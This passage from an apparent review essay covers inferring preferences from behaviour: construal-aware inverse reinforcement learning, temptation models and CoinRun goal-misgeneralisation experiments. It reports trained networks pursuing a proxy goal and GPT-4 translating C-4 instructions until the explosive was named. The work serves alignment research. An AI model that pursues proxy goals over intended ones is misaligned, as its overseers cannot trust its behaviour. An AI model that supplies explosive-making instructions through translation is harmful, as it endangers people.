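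The number of possible selections grows from 7 with three goods to 1,048,575 with 20. For two tablets and two known outcomes, Karni and Vierø's later model has nine states. An assignment of outcomes to states can give either known outcome in the four states where both tablets have known outcomes, and can also give the unknown outcome in the other five. This makes 2⁴ × 3⁵ = 3,888 assignments, and the theorem assumes that the shopper can rank every lottery over them. Once she discovers a third outcome, there are more than 322 million assignments.

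An observer who assumes that the shopper obeys the axioms needs far less data. A few well-chosen bets would be enough to measure the probabilities and v in the tablet example. The full record matters for checking whether she obeys the axioms. Schipper's test is especially demanding because no finite number of indifferent choices proves that E is null, although a single preference between arrangements that differ only in E shows that it isn't.

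### The unknown in general and kefir in particular

Even a complete record of a shopper's choices would not show how she ranks something she can't conceive of. Suppose two shoppers have never heard of kefir. They have the same beliefs, the same preferences among familiar goods and the same wariness of unfamiliar food. They will make the same choices from every shelf, accept the same bets and demand the same payments to commit to a plan. Then both taste kefir, and one likes it better than yoghurt while the other likes it less than milk.

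No one could have told them apart by their earlier choices. Karni and Vierø's axioms keep the values of familiar outcomes fixed when someone makes a discovery, but they don't tie the value of the new outcome to anything that came before, including v. Someone who dreads the unknown may love what she discovers. Vierø's model of long-term planning allows for this, because a person in it plans using her best estimate of how she will value undiscovered things. She may change course when she discovers one and still think her original plan was right given what she knew. The shop could measure her informed preference by handing out samples, much as the researchers let the mink try the pool, but the samples may also create a taste for kefir.

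An observer who sees the shopper pass over an unfamiliar bottle of kefir may still report that she prefers yoghurt to kefir. This can be correct as a de re report, which picks out the drink without implying that she has a concept of it, but the attitude it describes is her wariness of unfamiliar food. She would have passed over any other unfamiliar bottle too, so her choice is no evidence of her attitude to kefir in particular.

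## A pedestrian who does not know a route exists

Some agents know their options and lack only a concept of how to reach one of them, unlike the shopper who had never heard of kefir. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice is walking through a city to get a coffee. She strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food shop, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could cut through some of these buildings, which are unlocked, but she thinks they are all locked and goes to the fast-food shop. An observer who knows which buildings are unlocked sees her walk past a route to the bakery and concludes that she prefers fast food.

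Alice's partition puts locked and unlocked buildings in the same class. But she has a definite preference between two shops she knows, and the observer infers the opposite. Rane and colleagues also imagine someone waiting to cross a road who doesn't know that she is standing in a bike lane. A naive observer might think she was trying to get hit by a bicycle.

Their remedy is to infer the agent's reward and her construal, the simplified model she plans with, at the same time.

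### Inferring the reward and the construal together

In its Bayesian form, standard IRL starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function the agent might have, and updates it on the path she takes:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) P(R) / P(path).

The observer computes the likelihood P(path | R) by multiplying the probabilities that a softly optimal agent with reward R would take each step of the path. These step probabilities depend on the transition probabilities T. The standard method uses the true T, so it assumes that Alice's plans take account of every unlocked door.

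Rane and colleagues let her plan with different transition probabilities, T̃, which describe the city as she construes it:

P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(path).

In T̃, pushing an unlocked door leaves her on the pavement. She still walks through the real city, and T̃ affects only what she expects to happen. To infer her preference alone, an observer sums the posterior probability of each R over all the construals.

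Suppose an observer watches three of Alice's trips. On two of them the courtyard is enclosed, and she goes to the fast-food shop. On the third, a gate to the courtyard is open, and she goes to the bakery. The observer begins with even odds on which shop she prefers and on whether she knows the route through the buildings. On each trip, she has a 5% chance of going to the shop that doesn't fit her preference and knowledge.

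| She prefers | She knows the route | Two trips to fast food, bakery enclosed | One trip to the bakery, gate open | All three trips | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05² | 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95² | 0.95 | 0.8574 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95² | 0.05 | 0.0451 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | No | 0.95² | 0.05 | 0.0451 | 4.75% |

A reward-only observer assumes she knows the route, so it compares only the first and third rows. That gives a probability of 0.0024/(0.0024 + 0.0451), or 5%, that she prefers the bakery. A joint observer uses all four rows and gets 90.5%.

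Most of the evidence about her preference comes from the trip through the open gate. If the joint observer had seen only the other two trips, the probability that she prefers the bakery would be 33%, and more trips with the courtyard enclosed would barely change it. Someone who doesn't know the route will go to the fast-food shop whichever she prefers, so those trips carry almost no information about her preference. The observer needs to see at least one trip on which the missing concept doesn't affect her choice.

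The result also depends on the observer's prior probability that Alice didn't know the route. If that prior were only 5%, the two preferences would be equally likely after the three trips. If it were 1%, the probability that she prefers the bakery would be 19%. The reward-only observer's prior is zero.

The two observers make different, testable predictions. If someone tells Alice that the doors are unlocked, the joint observer expects her to go to the bakery next time with probability 86%, and the reward-only observer with probability 9.5%. This test would measure her informed preference and would require little of her because, like the sailor with scurvy, she lacks only a fact.

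### What ignoring the construal can cost

Suppose a machine learns from Alice's trips and then acts on her behalf. Rane and colleagues put a limit on how much value it could lose by ignoring her construal:

loss ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² × max Σ |T(s′|s, a) − T̃(s′|s, a)|.

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over states and actions. This last factor measures the mismatch between the construal and the truth where they differ most, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for complete disagreement. The limit therefore grows with the size of the rewards, with the mismatch and, very quickly, with the weight the agent gives to the future.

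Alice's mismatch is 2, because she is certain that a door will stay shut when it would certainly let her in. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 180. But every total then lies between −10 and 10, so no mistake could reduce the total by more than 20, and this limit is uninformative. The formula becomes informative only when the mismatch is below about 0.22. For example, if Alice thought that a door opened 80% of the time and it really opened 90% of the time, the mismatch would be 0.2 and the limit 18. With patient agents, the formula is therefore more useful for small errors about known possibilities than for a missing concept.

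The result comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which studies an expert who acts in a different environment from the learner's, as when an autonomous car learns from someone driving a car with different technical characteristics. Alice acts in the same city as everyone else but plans with a faulty map of it. This difference doesn't affect the result, because she never tries the doors and would walk the same way if they really were locked.

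A more important difference is that the theorem limits the value lost by the machine's policy, not the error in its estimate of the reward. Rane and colleagues conclude from it that an observer with the wrong transition probabilities may badly misjudge the reward. The table shows that this is true, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because potential shaping can change a reward a great deal without making the policy lose any value. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the loss. If the bakery is worth 1 to Alice and the fast-food shop 0.6, a machine that fetches her coffee from the fast-food shop loses her 0.4 on each errand.

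### Mazes and human judges

Rane and colleagues tested the joint method in three small mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. Most squares in a block are dark and impassable, but a few are light blue "notches" that a walker can cross. They simulated four kinds of walker, who either understood notches or treated every block as solid, and who preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. Each kind walked through each maze once, which produced twelve paths.

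Inference is hard when the walker prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. In two of the mazes, she can't see a way to the pink goal and settles for yellow, so she reaches pink only once in three attempts. The reward-only program confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred pink. When the walker understood notches, the two programs did equally well.

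The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised she could go through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. Across the four cases, people's judgements about preference correlated more strongly with those of the joint program (0.970) than with those of the reward-only program (0.757).

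Each correlation rests on only four data points. The first is statistically significant (p = 0.029) and the second isn't (p = 0.242), but with so few points the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The hard case is more persuasive than the correlations, because most people's answers in it matched the joint program's rather than the reward-only program's.

The experiment's instructions also gave people the idea they needed, by explaining that notches can be hard to see, that a walker might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker would go to her preferred colour if she thought she could reach it. The participants, like the program, chose between two construals that the researchers had supplied. The experiment shows that people can use a hypothesis about a missing concept, but not that they would have thought of it. Even with this help, 30% of them missed the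 right answer.

### False beliefs and temptation

Alice plans sensibly given what she knows. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) had already studied agents whose beliefs and planning can both be flawed. Their program jointly infers an agent's utilities, her beliefs about the world, how steeply she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and whether she foresees her own changes of mind.

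The changes of mind come from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further away, she values them at about $3.20 and $3.40, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100 instead. A *naive* agent doesn't predict this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and may choose a route that avoids temptation.

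In the researchers' example, a diner sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She had already passed a nearer branch of the same shop. If she knew about both branches and liked them equally, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. In another case, a diner takes a long way round to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it had closed.

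The noodle shop example shows the same limit as Alice's enclosed trips. If the diner thought the shop was open, her detour suggests that she likes noodles. If she didn't think so, whether she likes noodles has no effect on where she goes, so her path is no evidence either way.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's in three experiments.

- In the first, 120 people knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen her go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
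- In the second, people didn't know whether the diner had accurate information and hadn't seen her earlier trips. Thirty-one of them wrote explanations of the doughnut path and 40 of the detour. The program and the people agreed on the three best kinds of explanation for each path, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.
- In the third, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too.

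The last result is weak evidence that people don't simply infer preferences from the majority of choices. The paper reports 54% plus or minus 7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but with 50 yes-or-no answers, 7 points is about one standard error, so the interval should be roughly twice as wide. Both intervals include an even split.

The second experiment is more informative here than Rane and colleagues' study, because participants wrote their explanations from scratch. One wrote that the diner "did not know there was a closer location". So people can think of a gap in someone's knowledge without being prompted, at least when the setting is as familiar as a street of restaurants.

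However, Evans and colleagues model false beliefs, not missing concepts. Their diner assigns some probability to the noodle shop being open, so she has considered whether it is. Similarly, if Alice thought a door was 15% likely to be unlocked, she would have a reason to try it. If the bakery is worth 0.4 more to her than the fast-food shop and she expects to buy ten more coffees, trying the door once is worth about 0.15 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.6 to her, so she should try it unless that is very inconvenient. If she has never thought of walking through the buildings, she will never try the door. An observer could use this difference to tell a low probability from unawareness, but would need to watch many trips on which trying the door would take little effort.

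### An agent who is still learning

If Alice does try doors, she will learn from what happens, so her earlier choices will be a poor guide to what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out what she likes. She learns how much she enjoys each film, but the service has a record only of what she watches.

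They first assume that she has *no regret*, meaning that the average amount she loses per film by not always watching her favourite kind shrinks towards zero. A very simple predictor then finds her favourite by assigning a value of 1 to the kind she watched last and 0 to every other kind. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.5 and romances 0.2, and she watches a comedy, a romance and then two thrillers. She loses 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 1.3. If the predictor starts with romance and then copies her previous choice, it loses 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.1. In general, with rewards between 0 and 1, it can lose at most 1 more than she does, because it repeats her mistakes one step later.

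This predictor learns only which kind of film she likes best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this assumption no predictor can do much better. If she watches thrillers from the first day, she may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like every kind of film equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, and she has no regrets in either.

They also assume that she is softly optimal and that her estimates of what she likes approach the truth over time, so the frequencies of her choices become informative about her values. If she ends up choosing between thrillers and comedies in the ratio 73 to 27, and λ is 1, thrillers must be worth about log(73/27) ≈ 1 more to her than comedies. Given λ and her average frequencies so far, a predictor can recover the values of all the options up to an added constant, with an average error that shrinks as she learns. This guarantee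 starts only once she has tried every option, and it is weak when she chooses some option very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a predictor can also keep the total error in predicting her choice probabilities small, but the question is still open.

Neither assumption describes someone who is missing a concept. If Alice never tries the doors, she loses 0.4 on every trip for as long as the courtyard stays enclosed, so her average loss never shrinks. Her idea of what lies behind the doors doesn't get closer to the truth either, because nothing she does tests it. The copying predictor would rank the fast-food shop as best for her, and more data would never correct the error. These guarantees only cover people who know which options exist, even if they don't yet know how good each one is.

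### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count 11 unknowns in a problem with two states and two actions when the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about transitions all have to be estimated, but the agent's policy supplies only two numbers from which to estimate them.

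Economists usually close most of this gap by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs about the outcomes of her actions match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as her beliefs. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and point out that IRL methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still make it implicitly. The assumption is false for Alice because she does not know the route exists, so an economist who relied on it would make the same mistake as the reward-only observer.

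If an agent's preferences are known, an observer can instead infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then work out what the players believed about their chances, and they argued that these beliefs were distorted. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem, that an observer can recover how the environment works, up to some error, from the policy of an agent that performs well on many known goals. But this doesn't show how the agent pictures the environment, and the theorem applies only to agents that succeed at their goals, whereas Alice fails at the one that interests the observer.

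An observer who knows an agent's beliefs can infer her preferences from her behaviour, and one who knows her preferences can infer her beliefs. Rane and colleagues can infer both only because they allow just two possible preferences and two possible beliefs.

### When the observer cannot list what is missing

The joint observer interprets Alice correctly because its list of construals includes "doesn't know that the buildings are unlocked", which Rane and colleagues added themselves. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list would clearly not be enough for them.

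An incomplete list is sometimes harmless. Suppose Alice knows that the doors are unlocked but thinks that the public isn't allowed through. The observer hasn't listed this possibility, but "doesn't know that the buildings are unlocked" predicts the same trips, so the observer still puts 90% on the bakery. The mistake matters only if the observer tries to help, since telling her that the doors are unlocked wouldn't change her route.

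Suppose the bakery has just moved into the courtyard and hasn't put up a sign. Alice loved it at its old address, but she can't tell the new premises from the houses around them. She goes to the fast-food shop on all three trips, even when the gate is open. The joint observer, with the same four rows as before, now puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 2.6%. Her trips give no sign that this is a mistake, because a liking for fast food fits all three as well as any hypothesis could. The list of hypotheses can therefore be missing something even when there is no poor fit to reveal it.

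The observer could add a catch-all to the list, such as "something I haven't thought of", but would have to decide what it predicts. If it makes the two shops equally likely on every trip, three visits to the same shop are evidence against it, and giving it a tenth of the prior raises the probability that Alice prefers the bakery from 2.6% to only 4%. If instead the catch-all predicts whatever Alice did, it fits both preferences equally well, so the more weight it has, the closer the answer stays to the original even odds.

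Allowing every possible T̃ is no better, because nearly any path then fits nearly any reward. Alice might, for instance, believe that the door of the fast-food shop leads to the bakery. The same problem arises when the observer allows any planner, or any pattern of attention in a shopper.

Most work on construals avoids this by building them from the observer's own model. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), on which Rane and colleagues' method draws, defines a construal as a subset of a list of causes and their effects. This allows for an agent who lacks some of the observer's concepts, but not for one who has concepts the observer lacks. If Alice avoids the bakery on days when the good baker is off, and the observer knows nothing about bakers, no subset of the observer's model contains her reason. The construals also keep the states and utilities of the original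 task. An observer using the method can therefore discover that Alice has overlooked a door, but not that the reward depends on a distinction she doesn't make, such as whether her pastry contains butter or margarine.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to driving. Here a construal is the set of objects that a driver takes into account. When she plans, she ignores all other objects, along with any rewards or penalties attached to them. The researchers assume they know what she wants and infer what she tends to ignore. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 short trips past parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, and tried to recover each driver's biases. They could easily recover a tendency to ignore cones, each of which lost the driver 10 points if hit. A tendency to ignore parked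 cars was harder to recover. Hitting one lost the driver 100 points and ended the trip, so noticing parked cars is valuable enough in their model that drivers usually do it despite the bias.

They also ran the method on simulated drivers in real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, so it isn't confined to toy problems. But the exact calculation sums over every set of objects a driver might have noticed, which is 1,024 sets for ten objects and over a billion for thirty. It also requires a complete list of the objects. The model assumes that drivers weigh what is worth noticing, so it describes people who could notice the ice but doesn't cover those who have no idea what ice is.

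Another response is to accept more than one possible answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take, given what an observer doesn't know about its model of the world. For someone deciding whether to rely on Alice's habits, it may be enough to know that she could take either route once the doors have signs on them. However, this prediction about her behaviour does not establish which route she prefers.

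Sometimes the agent's own discovery gives the observer the missing idea. Suppose Alice follows a delivery driver through one of the buildings one morning, and from then on goes to the bakery every day. An observer who had never thought about doors can see that the streets are the same and her habits have changed, which is a reason to reconsider her earlier trips. She may have grown tired of fast food, but if she had already gone to the bakery once when the gate was open, it is more likely that she has learned something.

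## A game-playing network trained to reach a coin

Alice can learn about the doors on her own or from someone else, but the coin network from the opening example can't learn anything more once its programmers stop training it. In other ways the network is easier to study than a pedestrian, because researchers can redesign its surroundings, train another copy under different conditions and examine its internal workings.

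The example comes from an experiment first posted online in 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks on altered versions of simple video games. In a new environment, the networks kept their skills but seemed to pursue a different goal from the one that had earned them reward. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and Langosco and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration of it.

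### Moving the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin scores 10 points and ends the level, and there is no other way to score. A program generates the levels, so a network can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always putting the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At each step the network received only the pixels on the screen, with no memory of earlier screens.

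The trained network was good at reaching the end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The network generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a network in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained network did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

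*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and networks that had a memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. These networks also typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level, and they scored nearly the same when it was made invisible. Comparing the visible and invisible versions is better than comparing with the random program, because the same networks played both versions with the same skill.

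When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the network became much more likely to go for moved coins. Placing it at random in more levels increased this further. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to seek coins, but the original training did not require them to.

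### Why the training levels fit both goals

Suppose an observer is choosing between two reward functions, one that gives 10 for touching the coin and one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels the two always happen together, so every policy earns the same total under both functions. Watching the network play more training levels therefore can't show the observer which function describes it.

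Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who distinguish ambiguities like this one, which experiments on behaviour can resolve, from those that no such experiment can, such as the scale of a reward. Moving the coin is enough to distinguish the two goals.

Like the observer, the training process could not distinguish seeking the coin from seeking the end of the level. The scoring program rewarded the coin, but rewarding the end would have produced exactly the same scores, so the scores did not favour a coin-seeking network. Which goal a network learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that provide more frequent rewards.

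Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The algorithm compared rewarded and unrewarded screens from training with screens from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards in the new levels. A person can then look at a picture illustrating each candidate and choose the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The company was testing its own method, but the results show that little information was missing, since one answer to a yes-or-no question was enough to choose between the two goals.

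Even with the coin ruled out, the network might be heading for the right-hand end, heading for the wall there, or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "moving right" fits better. In another game, they trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. As with the frog's flies and pellets, each test eliminates only the descriptions that the experimenters thought to compare.

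An observer may also doubt that the network has any goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing one of a list of possible rewards with how probable it would be if the network were following a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the first explanation makes the path more probable and the network earns little reward. On simulated paths in a simple grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments such as CoinRun, and it depends on the observer's list of rewards, which in the grid had one reward for each square.

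### Whether the network has a concept of a coin

Testing the network with invisible coins doesn't show whether it lacks the concept of a coin or has the concept but is indifferent to coins, because it would score the same with visible and invisible coins in either case.

One result from Langosco and colleagues suggests that the coin had some influence on the network's behaviour. Their network missed the coin less often than they estimated a policy that treated it as invisible would, even when the coin was never moved during training. If this effect is real, some of the network's moves depended on the coin, so the network must have detected it in some way. But Armstrong and colleagues report that the two teams calculated their baselines differently, so the comparison calls for caution.

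Contrary to the assumption in the opening example, deleting the coin would almost certainly change a real network's internal state, because the first layers calculate numbers directly from the pixels. It is harder to find out whether that change reaches the layers that choose an action, and whether the network treats coins in different places as the same kind of thing.

The network has two outputs that share image-processing layers. The *actor* chooses the next move, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

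They also made *attribution maps*, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out strongly, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. They conclude that the wall appears to affect the estimate more than the coin does, though the coin may have some effect. The maps don't reliably show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate, since even a deadly buzzsaw can seem to raise it. Hilton and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), an earlier study of how CoinRun networks work internally.

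This evidence is about the critic, and the actor's moves don't always match the critic's estimates. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept going. So the actor may detect coins even though the critic's estimate doesn't depend on them. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect coins from the activity in the layers just before the actor's output, then alter the activity that the classifier relied on and see whether the network's moves changed. The second step is needed because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its moves.

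Another approach is to see how easily the network learns to use the distinction. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. They illustrate this with a program that books flights by giving weights to cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. A programmer could easily make it choose the most expensive flight by changing the weights, but couldn't make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights this way, because it has no feature for that. The program lacks this concept, whereas a program that gave cost a weight of zero would have the concept of cost but be indifferent to it.

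Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent for an extra 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, and afterwards it got the coin much more often. Perhaps the network could already distinguish coins and only had to learn to approach them. But it had also already learned to run and jump, so the extra training may have been enough to create a coin detector. A comparison with a network that definitely had no such detector would be useful. Together with the attribution maps, the improvement slightly favours the view that the network already had an unused concept of a coin, or something close to one.

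The concepts a network does use are easier to identify, because its mistakes reveal them. In a third game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying. This suggests it classed the pictures with real keys.

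### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test of what an agent intends. Suppose someone waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be just as good if that outcome were guaranteed.

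The test distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. A man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. If he were guaranteed the money even without the fire, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed even without the fire, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

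Let U(π) be the expected utility of the agent's policy π, and let U(π′ | o) be the expected utility of an alternative policy π′ when the outcome o is guaranteed. The agent intends o if, for some alternative π′,

U(π) ≤ U(π′ | o).

If no single outcome satisfies this condition but a set of outcomes does, the agent intends every outcome in the set, provided that no smaller part of the set satisfies it. The table applies the test to three hypothetical networks that run to the right when they could stand still.

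| What the network values | Running right | Standing still | Standing still, coin guaranteed | Does it intend to get the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin (10) | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| The right-hand end (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The coin (6) and the right-hand end (4) | 10 | 0 | 6 | Yes, together with reaching the end |

In the last row, the network would still have a reason to run if only the coin were guaranteed, so an observer would have to guarantee both outcomes to discover that it wanted the coin. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every set of outcomes is impractical.

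An observer who doesn't know the agent's utilities can use a behavioural version of the test by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy after the outcome is guaranteed, and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

They apply the behavioural version to both kinds of CoinRun network. The network trained with the coin always at the end keeps running to the right when a coin is placed directly in front of it, so they conclude it didn't intend to get the coin. The network trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, so they conclude it did intend to get the coin.

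The conclusion about the second network is safer. Its behaviour changed with the position of the coin, so it must have registered the coin or something that always accompanies it, such as a patch of a certain colour. But Ward and colleagues note that their test assumes the observer and the agent share the same causal model of the environment, which is doubtful for the first network. If that network can't register coins, a coin's position can't affect what it does, whatever it was trying to achieve. Similarly, if a gardener receives a letter saying that her plants will grow without water, but it's in a language she can't read, she will keep watering them. That doesn't show that she doesn't care whether they grow.

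Langosco and colleagues suggest a less extreme possibility, that a network trained to pursue a coin in one place may not recognise it elsewhere. The network might have a concept like "coin beside a wall". If the coin were moved, the thing the network was pursuing would no longer exist, and the network might run to the end of the level to look for it. An observer would see the same behaviour from a network whose only goal was to move right.

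This use of the test also has practical difficulties. A coin placed in front of the character is easy to get, but the network doesn't yet have it. The researchers could instead award the 10 points at the start of the level, but the network sees only the screen, so it couldn't know it had them. Even if it knew, it would lose nothing by running on, so running and standing still would be equally good. Ward and colleagues assume in their proof that the agent would then stop running. A trained network might continue out of habit, even if it had learned to run in order to get the coin.

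Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference between the observer's description and the agent's with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who, unknown to him, is his uncle. They say that Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, nor to kill his uncle by running him over. Their original definition gives this answer because it uses Louis's own model of the situation, in which the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and so concerns what he intends under his own description (de dicto). The behavioural version uses the observer's model, so it can misidentify the agent's intentions when the observer draws a distinction that the agent doesn't, or misses one that the agent draws.

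Guaranteeing an outcome can also give the agent a concept it wasn't using. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. But GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, like the buyer who learned about lawsuits from the contract. Or it may already have made the connection, and naming the explosive led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

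### What behaviour in training rules out elsewhere

An observer may want to predict what an agent will do in a new environment without deciding what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves how much an observer can predict from the agent's behaviour in training. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in its own model of the world, where utilities lie between 0 and 1. The observer knows only that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment.

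Now someone changes the environment so that a condition z always holds. When there is no other information about the agent's situation, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P(z | d) E[Y | d, z] > P(z | d*) E[Y | d*, z] + 1 − P(z | d*).

Here P(z | d) is how often z held in training when the agent chose d, and E[Y | d, z] is the average utility in those cases. In words, the worst that d could do must be better than the best that d* could do. The observer knows from training how each decision turned out when z held, but for all other cases has to allow that under z the utility of d might have been 0 and the utility of d* might have been 1.

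The paper's example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. The first treatment worked for all of these patients and the second for half. A new drug now brings every patient to that level. The left-hand side of the inequality is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the second treatment. The program may believe that the second treatment would work better for the other 60% once they had taken the drug.

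The same inequality applies to CoinRun if we treat each run through a level as a single decision to go for the coin or ignore it. Let z be the condition that the coin is in the middle of the level. This never happened in the original training, so the inequality becomes 0 > 1 and rules out nothing. Even if going for a moved coin always succeeded and ignoring it always failed, the observer could be certain what the network would do only if the coin were in the middle in more than half the training levels.

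Yet Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change the network's behaviour greatly. The theorem supports much weaker conclusions because it allows for every model that fits the data, including one in which the coin would have been worthless if moved in the other 98% of levels. If observers can assume that the network's model treats the coin's position as unrelated to anything else that affects the result, they can learn from the 2% how much each decision is worth to the network when the coin has moved. Without some such assumption, an observer who knows that the environment will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

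All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility. If the agent may be pursuing something else, and the observer knows nothing about how that relates to the recorded utility, behaviour in training rules out no decision in the new environment. If the observer knows that the two are closely related, some limits remain. Suppose the medical program counts as successes at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes at the relevant blood pressure. The program could then value the first treatment at most 0.64 less than the second, compared with at most 0.4 less in the original example. For CoinRun, the observer would need to know how often getting a moved coin also satisfies the network's own goal, but training levels without moved coins provide no evidence about this.

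### Training on levels that separate the goals

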